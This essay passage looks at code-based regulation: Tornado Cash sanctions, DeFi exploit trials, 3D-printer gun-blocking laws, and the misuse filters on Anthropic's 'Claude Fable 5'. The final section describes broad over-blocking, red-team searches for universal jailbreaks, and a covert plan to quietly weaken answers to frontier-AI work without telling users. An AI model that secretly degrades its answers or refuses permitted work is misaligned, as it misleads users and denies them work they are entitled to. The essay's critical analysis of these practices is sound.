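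On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which bars Americans from dealing with anyone on it. OFAC issued a revised designation in November, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Unlock Blockchain reports that the Treasury accused the service of facilitating over $7 billion in illicit transactions, including funds linked to the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

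The Tornado Cash contracts kept working after the sanctions. Someone demonstrated this by using them to send small sums to celebrities, who had no way to refuse the money.

### How far block producers complied

A transaction takes effect only once it is in a block, so the people who assemble blocks could enforce the sanctions. Since Ethereum's redesign in September 2022, ether owners called validators have taken turns adding blocks, but most get ready-made blocks through a program called MEV-Boost. Specialists called builders choose and order the transactions in these blocks. Intermediaries called relays then offer the most profitable block to the validator, who signs it without seeing its contents.

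Some people hoped this would make censorship harder, since there is little point in pressuring validators over contents they cannot see. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that the separation did not appear to prevent censorship. Several relays promised to exclude sanctioned transactions, and validators who wanted to comply could connect only to those relays. According to the tracking website MEV Watch, relays with such a policy handled more than 70 per cent of new blocks at the peak in November 2022.

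The effect on any one transaction was small. *SoK* (2022), a review of ways to limit the profits block producers make from ordering transactions, found that the median wait to enter a block was 8.87 seconds for ordinary transactions and 14.93 seconds for sanctioned ones.

Partial refusal does little to keep a transaction out. If three-quarters of block producers exclude it and each block's producer is chosen at random, the chance that it misses ten blocks in a row, which take two minutes, is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. To keep the transaction out permanently, nearly every producer would have to refuse it, or most of them would have to reject any block that contained it.

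Every relay also let some sanctioned transactions through, including the relays that promised to comply. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* found the largest gaps just after OFAC had updated its list. Until the update of 8 November 2022, Flashbots was the only relay with a perfect record, according to *SoK*. Three weeks after that update, it was still passing transactions that involved a newly listed address. Unlike a bank, which can sometimes reverse a payment it should have stopped, a relay cannot remove a transaction from the record.

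The sanctions had a much bigger effect on users. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. Use fell sharply after the sanctions and had not recovered by the end of that period. The pools for large deposits emptied first. Smaller pools also give less privacy, because each withdrawal could match fewer deposits, so people who were willing to defy the sanctions had less reason to use the service.

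Companies that connect ordinary wallets to Ethereum contributed to this decline by blocking requests to Tornado Cash. Its main website also went offline. Skilled users could still reach the contracts directly, but most people depend on such services. The sanctions worked partly through these intermediaries, as Lessig would have expected. The figures for the period after the sanctions ended are less informative because they cover only about three months. One of the developers was awaiting trial during that time, so users may have stayed away for other reasons.

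### Property that nobody owns

Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued the Treasury. The statute behind the sanctions allows the president to block property in which a foreign person has an interest, so the judges had to decide whether a program that nobody controls is property. The trial judge thought it was, and gave "heightened deference" to OFAC's own definition of property, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. He found that the organisation running Tornado Cash had an interest in the smart contracts because they earned it revenue, and he compared them to vending machines, which make contracts with customers automatically.

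On 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. The judges reasoned that owning something includes being able to keep other people from using it, and nobody could do that with these contracts. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) summarises the ruling as holding that immutable smart contracts are not property under the sanctions legislation. The court rejected the analogy to a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner and these contracts do not, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

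The ruling did not cover contracts that someone can still alter. The judges recognised that criminals use Tornado Cash, but thought Congress would have to update the 1977 statute.

The Treasury did not appeal, and on 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, citing "novel legal and policy issues". Government lawyers argued in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) that the removal left the trial court with nothing to decide. The judge disagreed because the Treasury could later restore the sanctions, and in April he barred it from enforcing them.

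### The developers on trial

The ruling protected the contracts but not their developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for laundering $1.2 billion. Pertsev argued that he could not control what users did with immutable contracts. The judges replied that Tornado Cash worked as he and his colleagues had designed it, and that they should have built in a way to act against abuse if they had wanted one. He appealed, and left prison under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare his case.

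American prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Two years later a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. At a hearing in April 2026, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction (DL News, *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*). She had not ruled by late August, when she moved the retrial on the other charges to 26 April 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

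The DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for financial services built on smart contracts, supported Storm. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Fights for Acquittal in Court* (2026) quotes the fund's warning that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused". The warning goes too far, because prosecutors accused Storm of running a business. He and his colleagues had kept control of the website most people used to reach the contracts, and they stood to profit from a token linked to the service.

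A programmer who publishes a contract and then maintains a website for it cannot easily tell when this work becomes a money transmitting business. A bipartisan bill introduced in February 2026 would protect developers from criminal prosecution for what others do with their code.

### "The code allowed it" as a defence

The argument in The DAO letter has since reached the courts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. He traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's token, and the program then let him borrow other users' money against his holdings at the inflated price. He called it a "successful and legal trading strategy". Mango's token holders voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned the rest. They also promised not to pursue criminal charges, but that promise could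 not bind prosecutors.

A jury convicted Eisenberg on three counts of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. The following year Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that two failed because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York, where they had brought the case.

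The remaining charge was wire fraud, which in this case required a false statement that mattered to the deal, and the judge found none. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button committed anyone to repay. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the platform itself measured the collateral's value.

Prosecutors appealed, and DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out their argument. They say that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also deny that a blockchain makes this case unusual, because banks use programs to approve loans and Mango's operators could pause their platform, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

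The case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno involved MEV-Boost, the program that validators use to buy blocks. Some trading bots look for large pending orders, buy just before them and sell just afterwards at the higher price. Prosecutors said that in April 2023 the brothers placed orders to bait these bots. When one of their own validators had its turn to add a block, they used a false signature and a bug to see the block's contents early. They then rearranged the transactions so that the bots bought tokens they could not resell. The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

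At the brothers' trial in 2025, prosecutors told the jury, "Just because something is possible doesn't make it legal", and claimed that the brothers had deceived the bots by presenting themselves as an "honest validator", according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrency, opposed this theory in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*.

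The theory has an obvious weakness. Engineers call a validator honest if it follows the network's protocol, but taking part in a network isn't clearly a promise to other traders to follow that protocol.

The jurors deliberated for three days without agreeing (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers because she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation. She said their transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she stressed that she was not deciding whether they had acted morally or had committed another crime.

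Both judges applied the ordinary law of fraud, and neither accepted that code replaces it. Someone who sends a program valid instructions may not have lied to anybody, so the defence seems strongest where a platform has published only code. Clear terms might have changed the result in Eisenberg's case, which would explain why prosecutors put so much weight on the user guide. Legislatures could also make it an offence to exploit a contract, whether or not anyone is lied to.

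Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a different problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a company had undone what its program did. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off its supply of outside market prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when it had too little price information. Quoine's program, which was automatically closing other customers' positions, bought about 309 ether for them at that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible.

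The law sometimes releases a party from a contract if the other side knew that it was making a serious mistake. Two programs had made this deal, so four of the five judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from when he wrote the software until the trades. He had set the price as a precaution and was not planning to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest trader would think on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine cancel them.

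Mance's approach seems fairer to the customers whose positions the exchange had closed, since nobody who saw those prices could have believed they were genuine. But the majority's approach gives traders more certainty. Under both approaches, whether the code's result stood depended on contract law and on terms written in English. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, noted that these programs only did what their programmers had told them to, and he left open how the law should treat an AI system that makes its own decisions.

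### Whether state law or code prevails

In *Blockchain and the Law* (2018), Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright call the rules that blockchain programs carry out automatically *lex cryptographica*, extending Reidenberg's *lex informatica*. Because these programs can run without a company operating them, people can use them to build markets and payment systems that ignore national laws and that governments cannot easily shut down. De Filippi and Wright saw benefits in this but feared that a rule of code might displace the rule of law. They also thought that states would keep considerable influence through internet providers, block producers, developers and the businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

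In *Regulation by Blockchain* (2019), the law professor Karen Yeung expects state law to insist on its supremacy, though she thinks the conflict depends on why people use a system. She predicts a game of cat and mouse between the authorities and people who use code to evade the law, but thinks states will welcome code that helps people carry out legal duties more cheaply. In between are people who want to deal with one another without the cost of lawyers and courts, and she foresees an uneasy coexistence between their systems and the law.

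Tornado Cash is mostly a case of cat and mouse, and the results partly support both books. No government stopped the contracts, as De Filippi and Wright's account would predict. The state had much more success against the people around them, since many users left and courts convicted two developers. Yeung's view needs one refinement, because the law that prevailed in the Fifth Circuit restrained the government. Judges there freed the contracts from sanctions by reading a statute narrowly, and Congress could amend that statute.

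The DAO fits neither account as neatly, because its own users overrode its code before any court had heard a case. Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, has since used a fork to recover $9 million after an attack on a trading service, according to DL News. To get such an exception, victims must persuade enough of the people who run the network, and those people have no duty to do the same for the next victims.

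Programmers who release a contract now face conflicting legal incentives. Under the Fifth Circuit's ruling, they can protect it from sanctions by giving up the power to change it, but under the reasoning of the court that sentenced Pertsev, doing so may count against them when criminals use the contract. They can avoid that risk by publishing anonymously, as Bitcoin's inventor did, but then courts may be unable to find anyone to hold responsible for the program.

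## 3D printers that must refuse to make guns

Unlike the code of The DAO or Tornado Cash, the rule that manufacturers must put into 3D printer software in New York comes from a legislature. On 27 May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a state budget that will eventually ban the sale of 3D printers unless they check every design and block any for a gun. A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, and the same machine can produce a toy, an artificial hand or the frame of a pistol. About a third of American states already ban or regulate home-made guns without serial numbers, according to *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026). New York's law is new because it regulates the printers instead of the people who use them.

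### What New York ordered

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a new section of state law, bars a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. Illegal parts include devices that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun, and the frame or receiver (the body that holds a gun's firing mechanism), even if unfinished. The law also counts computer-controlled machines that carve objects out of solid material as printers, so it covers the mills in car and aircraft factories.

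The printer needs a clean result before it starts, so if the check fails or never finishes, the printer refuses the job just as it would if the check had identified a gun. Robodebt's designers also had to choose what would happen when information was missing. New York's legislators made their choice in a public statute, and a wrong refusal will usually harm a person much less than a false debt.

The legislature left the technical standard to the Division of Criminal Justice Services, which will issue binding rules after a working group recommends how well the blocking must perform and how manufacturers should guard against circumvention. The division, the Department of State and the State University of New York must convene the group, which will include experts in fields such as 3D printing, artificial intelligence, firearms regulation and consumer safety. The division may also keep a library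 of forbidden designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and may ask another agency or a university to help run it. Printer makers, software vendors and some outside experts can use the library, but the division must forbid them to publish its contents.

The sales ban has no fixed starting date. The working group had to convene within 90 days of the signing and has a year to report, after which the division has nine months to issue rules. The ban begins one year after the rules are issued, which will be around May 2029 if everyone uses all the time allowed. If the group reports that blocking is not technologically feasible, the division need not issue rules until the group changes its mind, and the ban can't start without them. Feasibility alone is an odd test, since a printer that refused every file would pass it. In practice, the group will have to judge how many wrong refusals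 owners should tolerate, and the law doesn't specify a number.

The ban applies to sellers. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the companion section, the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The law also sets a penalty of $5,000 per product, but its wording covers only members of the gun industry, which does not obviously include ordinary printer shops. Only gunsmiths with both state and federal licences may buy an unblocked printer, and they first need written authorisation from the attorney general. Other owners cannot apply for an exception, even when a printer blocks a harmless job.

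An owner who removes the block commits no offence under these two sections. But under the New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), the budget bill that contains the printer law, making an untraceable gun is a felony, and giving gun files to someone without both licences can be a misdemeanour.

### How California's offence disappeared

California's AB 2047 at first went further. Under the June 2026 version, shops could sell only printers whose manufacturers had attested to the state that the printers contained blocking technology, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The ban on selling other printers would have started in December 2029. The bill also made it a crime to knowingly "disable, deactivate, uninstall, or otherwise circumvent" the block with the intent to manufacture firearms, according to a California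 Senate analysis for a different committee, also titled *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported the EFF's argument that this offence would effectively criminalise software from independent open-source developers. The intent requirement addressed much of that objection, because someone who installed another program to print faster would not be trying to make a gun. It also made the offence narrower than section 1201, which some courts apply even when the person who breaks a digital lock infringes no copyright.

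The final version of AB 2047 dropped both the offence and the fixed date. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) announced on 26 September that the bill had become law. The law adds only to the Civil Code, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), and the digest in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) no longer mentions a crime of disabling the block.

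The sales ban now depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for industry. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the department has two years to issue its own guidance or regulations. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. The act exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry and lets the department add other exceptions.

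Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argued that reliable detection is impossible and predicted that ASTM will therefore never issue a standard, which would leave the act "effectively neutered". He may be right, though companies that sell detection software have a strong incentive to help ASTM write one. California has enacted a ban that may never stop any printer sales. If it does take effect, ASTM, which Californians do not elect, will have written its central terms. People may also have to pay to read those terms, because ASTM normally sells its standards.

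### What the gun figures show

Supporters want to close a gap in ordinary gun law. Licensed dealers run background checks and sell guns with serial numbers, but a felon or a teenager with a printer can avoid both. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2047, says it stops printed guns "at the source", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026).

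In 2017 American police told federal agencies about roughly 1,600 privately made guns they had recovered. By 2023 the yearly figure was almost 27,500, according to a Justice Department report that Lieb cites. The report did not separate printed guns from those assembled from kits, and some of the increase may reflect more diligent reporting by police. In California, the number of untraceable guns recovered in crimes fell by 17 per cent in 2025 and by 37 per cent since 2021, according to the governor's figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The state had tightened its law on such guns in 2022, so regulating people and sellers may have worked. But printed guns could still be replacing kit guns even as the total falls.

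Individual seizures show that some people print guns in quantity. *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement by the gun-control group Moms Demand Action, lists 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. At a convicted felon's home in Felton, police found two printers and 38 untraceable guns, some printed. These seizures cannot show how common the practice is. According to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, police in New York must now report the printed guns they recover, which may produce better evidence.

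Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said the law could be a "complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes a more modest hope that the inconvenience will discourage most would-be gun makers, which is also Lessig's argument about the wire fence. The inconvenience could plausibly deter a teenager who downloads and prints a well-known design, but it is much less likely to deter someone who sells guns for a living.

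### Hooks, pipes and hand drills

The most likely method compares each design's shape with those in the library and rejects close matches. An employee of Physna, which develops such technology, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and ready for this job. But finding similar shapes is easier than knowing what an object is for. Rory Mir of the EFF said that a harmless pipe can look like a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hanger can look like a device for converting a rifle to automatic fire. Stevenson argues that if printers accept hand drills, gun designers will make their guns look like hand drills.

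Even a small error rate could produce many false positives, because gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every million jobs are gun parts, and that the check catches 95 of them and wrongly refuses one lawful job in a thousand. It would refuse about 1,000 lawful jobs, more than ten for every gun part it stopped. A stricter setting would catch more gun parts but also refuse more lawful jobs.

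Determined people could also evade the check. They can alter a design or split it into pieces, as EFF (2026) pointed out, or build their own printer from widely available equipment. Bill Decker, the executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that "it's not going to work", although his association supports the legislation in both states. California legislators weakened the requirement during the debate. An early version of AB 2047 required algorithms to defeat a technically skilled user, while a later one required them only to make foreseeable circumvention substantially less likely. The EFF treated this change as an admission that the technology would fail. It could equally be a more honest acknowledgement that a block can stop only people who won't try very hard.

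Privacy depends on where the check takes place. In Make:'s *Now lawmakers will have to develop their own solution*, Stevenson describes two possibilities. A manufacturer could store the library in every printer, but that would distribute the forbidden designs to the public. Or the printer could send each file to a company's computers, which would give the company access to artists' unpublished work and firms' prototypes. There may be a third possibility. Content ID compares fingerprints of songs instead of the songs themselves, and a printer might similarly store descriptions too crude to print from, but cruder descriptions would probably cause more mistakes.

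The effect on open-source firmware is harder to avoid. Firmware is the program inside a printer that controls its motors and heater. Many printers use open-source firmware, which owners can inspect, improve and replace, so an owner could install a version without the check. To prevent this, a manufacturer would have to block all firmware but its own. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* warned that open-source printers might become unusable in New York, and that a company offering the check as a service might charge for every print job. The EFF suspects that established manufacturers would welcome rules that keep out competitors and tie owners to their products. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes the complaint that "We don't require lathes to phone home before turning metal," but New York's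 definition of a printer is broad enough to include computer-controlled lathes.

### What the legislators settled

New York's legislators themselves decided which machines and gun parts the rule covers, that a printer must wait for a clean result, and that only licensed gunsmiths can have an exemption. They also decided to keep the library confidential, with good reason, since publishing it would hand out gun designs. As a result, an owner whose printer refuses to make a hook may never learn which gun part it resembled.

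Legislators did not decide how similar a file must be to a gun part before the printer refuses it, how many mistakes are acceptable, whether a company may see and keep its customers' designs, or how an owner can challenge a refusal. The law lists subjects that the working group must address, and neither privacy nor wrongful refusals is among them. The EFF objects that the group has no duty to work openly or protect consumers, and says that in many respects legislators "passed a vibe". That is unfair to the parts they did settle, but they left experts and officials to set the acceptable error rate, which matters most to ordinary owners. The public should get another chance to object, because New York agencies normally have to invite comments on a draft rule.

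The printer law passed inside a budget bill that also dealt with liquor licences and car insurance, which made careful debate less likely. Even so, legislators changed it after protests. They reduced sharing and possessing gun files from felonies to misdemeanours, and dropped a requirement that shops sell all printers in person.

The EFF expects manufacturers to build one version that satisfies New York and sell it everywhere. Eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six more require serial numbers, according to Lieb, so the block could also stop people in states where printing a gun for oneself is legal. The National Rifle Association, which opposes the law, regards home gunmaking as a proud American tradition. People in other states who share that view could be restricted by New York's legislature, which they had no vote in electing.

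### Banknotes and drones

Central banks obtained a similar rule without any public vote. In January 2004 users of Photoshop CS, Adobe's image-editing program, discovered that it would not open pictures of some banknotes. Adobe acknowledged that it had added the check at the request of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group and had not told its customers. The banks had supplied finished code, and Adobe did not know how it worked. American law allows colour illustrations of banknotes if they are one-sided and much larger or smaller than the originals. The check therefore blocked designers making lawful advertisements as well as counterfeiters.

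This is the mixture of public and private power that worried Lessig, because customers could not tell who had made the rule. Yet the check caused little lasting protest, probably because few people need to edit pictures of money. Detecting banknotes is also much easier than detecting guns. Central banks issue a limited number of designs and can print machine-readable marks on them. Guns have no single design, as the EFF notes, and people who draw gun files are unlikely to add marks that help printers block them.

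In 2013 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for consumer drones, began blocking its drones from taking off near certain airports and other sensitive places, although American law did not require this. After a government employee crashed a DJI drone at the White House in January 2015, the company issued an update to keep its drones out of central Washington. Pilots who had official permission to fly in a blocked area still had to ask DJI to unlock the drone, so a private company could hold up a flight that the authorities had approved.

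In January 2025 DJI replaced the American blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss, much as European drivers can override a speed warning. The company said this returned control to pilots, who are legally responsible for their flights. It also pointed out that the authorities could now identify drones from their broadcast signals, so detection could partly replace prevention. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change could matter a great deal for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Days earlier, a drone had damaged the wing of a plane fighting fires in Los Angeles. Nobody outside DJI voted on either introducing the blocks or removing them.

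The New York bill that requires 3D printers to block guns relies on criminal law to control drones. Flying a drone over an airport, a school or a gathering of 500 people without permission can be a misdemeanour, but the bill doesn't make the drone block the flight. It exempts many lawful flights, and a court can consider whether the pilot reasonably believed that the person who gave permission had the authority to do so. Treating the two differently may be sensible, because many people have good reasons to fly near a school, while very few New Yorkers may lawfully print a gun.

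### When an act becomes impossible

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designing products, places or processes so that people cannot do what a regulator wants to prevent. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he contrasts this with rules, which tell people what they ought to do but leave them able to do otherwise. He imagines a golf club whose members drive their carts where they should not. The club can appeal to their consideration for others, which gives them a moral reason to stop, or install cameras and threaten penalties, which gives them a selfish one. It can also buy carts that stop automatically at the boundary, whatever the driver's reasons.

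Brownsword fears that a community which relies heavily on such methods will lose the habit of doing right because it is right. With printed guns this loss seems slight, as it did with speeding, because the potential victim is equally safe whether people refrain by choice or because the technology stops them. Brownsword still accepts some technological management, most readily when it protects the basic conditions for human life. For other purposes, he wants communities to debate and agree on its use. New York's law, despite its gaps, meets that test better than the secret check in Photoshop.

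A more practical problem is the loss of a trial. Someone accused of making a gun part has a lawyer and a presumption of innocence, and can tell a jury that the object was a wall hook. If a printer refuses to make the hook, the printer's owner has broken no law but gets no hearing. Courts will also hear fewer disputes about what counts as a gun part. The working group and the manufacturers will settle that question instead, by choosing which designs go in the library and how similar an object must be for the printer to refuse it.

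People accused of making guns in New York will keep the protections of criminal law, but owners whose lawful print jobs fail the check need a substitute for them. Replacing the refusal with a warning like DJI's would not work, because anyone who meant to print a gun could dismiss it. A reviewer who could release wrongly refused jobs would correct mistakes without giving every owner an override, though someone would have to pay for the review and decide how long owners should wait. The law allows the working group to recommend such a procedure but does not require it.

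## The misuse filters on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable AI model it had offered to the general public. Separate AI systems check every request and stop the model from answering many questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two main reasons for the filters. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and its skill in biology could help someone design a dangerous virus as well as a gene therapy. Anthropic also gave selected customers the same model with some filters removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The company chose the forbidden topics, wrote the detailed rules and ran the system that applied them, whereas New York's legislators had at least named the gun parts that printers must block.

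### How the filters work

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one of its classifiers. Staff wrote what they call a constitution, a set of rules for distinguishing forbidden from permitted content. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about the values it wants Claude to have.) They asked internal and external experts to comment, produced training data based on the rules, and retrained the classifier on it. Then they checked that it still caught harmful requests. The constitution is the safety specification, but users encounter only the trained classifier.

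Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document about the model, describes the cybersecurity filter's two stages in more detail. First, a probe, a detector that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe finds something suspicious, a second language model examines the conversation, and whether it is blocked depends on both results. Engineers trained this second model on examples of forbidden exchanges, including imitations of the tricks they most feared, and then used automated attackers to generate more examples.

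When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app shows the user a notice about the switch. Programmers who use Fable 5 in their own software get a refusal and the category of reason for it, unless they have arranged for a substitute. With the fallback, a mistaken block does less harm than a printer's refusal, since a pupil who asks about cell division still gets a good answer.

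Anthropic made many of these mistakes on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A request must look clearly safe to get through. The margin catches more disguised attacks, and a small gap in the filter may let through only the harmless requests within the margin. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and its filters blocked almost everything in biology.

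At launch, the filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it isn't an error rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom presumably never asked about viruses or software flaws, so a biologist would have encountered the filters far more often.

The wide margin was meant to protect against jailbreaks. Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' data from the model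 for 30 days, even for customers who could previously choose to have none stored.

### What a blocked user can find out

Anthropic's public documents describe the classifier's constitution without reproducing it. Users can read only a list of topics. An Anthropic guide for developers, for example, lists the building of exploits and malware, "lab methods or molecular mechanisms", and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A biology teacher could not tell from that list which parts of a lesson the filter would block. Anthropic has much the same reason to withhold the details as New York has to keep its library of gun designs confidential, because a detailed rulebook would help people stay just outside what the filter blocks.

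The filters may also block users because of text they didn't write. According to an Anthropic help page, the filters check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and its memory of earlier conversations. A programmer who asks for a summary of a long document may therefore have to guess which paragraph triggered them.

Someone who thinks a block is wrong can press "Send feedback". Anthropic tells users that these reports help it narrow the filters. Narrower filters may help later users, as correcting a program does in Grimmelmann's account, but the person who complained has meanwhile had to use the weaker model. The formal appeal form is for people whose accounts Anthropic has banned, and Anthropic has warned them to expect slower replies than normal.

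A ban is also the main penalty for people who keep trying to get around the filters, because the company can ban users who repeatedly violate its usage policy. The Copyright Office reads section 1201 to mean that talking a model out of its safety rules does not alone break that law.

In an email that a customer posted in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) invited approved security professionals to report suspected false positives on a form and promised that staff would "review the specific block". Ordinary users of Fable 5 have no similar procedure, and neither do New York's printer owners.

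### How many reviewers it would take

Anthropic could not realistically have a person check every block. Suppose, with invented figures, that people hold ten million sessions a day, the filters intervene in 4 per cent of them, and a quarter of those interventions are mistakes. The filters would then intervene in 400,000 sessions a day and wrongly interrupt 100,000 of them, or 1 per cent of all sessions.

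A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can handle 96 in an eight-hour day. Nobody knows in advance which blocks are mistakes, so staff would have to check all 400,000, which would take nearly 4,200 reviewers. Checking only the 100,000 mistakes would take over 1,000. Many reviewers would need to know enough virology or computer security to recognise a dangerous request. Five minutes is also a short time to decide whether to overrule a computer, and judging by the Michigan figures, a hurried human check may be of little use.

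Hearing appeals would cost much less than checking every block. If 1% of wrongly blocked users appealed, the company would receive 1,000 good appeals a day, which about ten people could handle. Even with nine bad appeals for every good one, it would need only about 100 reviewers. Attackers could use appeals to learn the filter's limits, so reviewers might have to keep their reasons short. The cost of checking every block is therefore a weak argument against allowing appeals.

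Appeals would still miss most mistakes, as YouTube's disputes do, so Anthropic would need to review a random sample of blocked sessions to find what share were blocked by mistake. A few thousand sessions would be enough for a good estimate, and an outside auditor could check the result if customers' privacy could be protected.

### The limits users were not meant to see

The filter on developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, worked differently from the rest. It applied to work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the system card's original statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for instance by changing the user's prompt or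 adjusting the model's internal activity. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than one in a thousand organisations.

News reports disagree about whether Anthropic disclosed this. An earlier version of the system card described the restriction, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation did not mention it. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the card's list of changes for 11 June includes a note that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. Willison had copied out the passage the day before. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, preserved a further sentence, in which Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

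Engadget also reported that Fable 5 quietly passed these requests to a weaker model, but according to the original passage, it would not switch models. Users would instead get a worse answer from the model they had chosen, which made the restriction harder to detect.

Anthropic had therefore published the rule but did not intend to tell people when it applied the rule to them. Few customers would read the 319-page document that contained it, and even those who had could not tell whether the rule had caused a poor answer. A researcher might have spent weeks on a method that failed because of the model's deliberately weakened answers.

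Protests began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of them. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else who tried to do the same.

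On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that requests caught by this filter would switch visibly to Opus 4.8, like those about biology, but it kept the restriction itself.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. The company said that people can probe a visible filter, so engineers must make it robust, which takes time. An invisible filter can be aimed more narrowly, it said, which had let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives.

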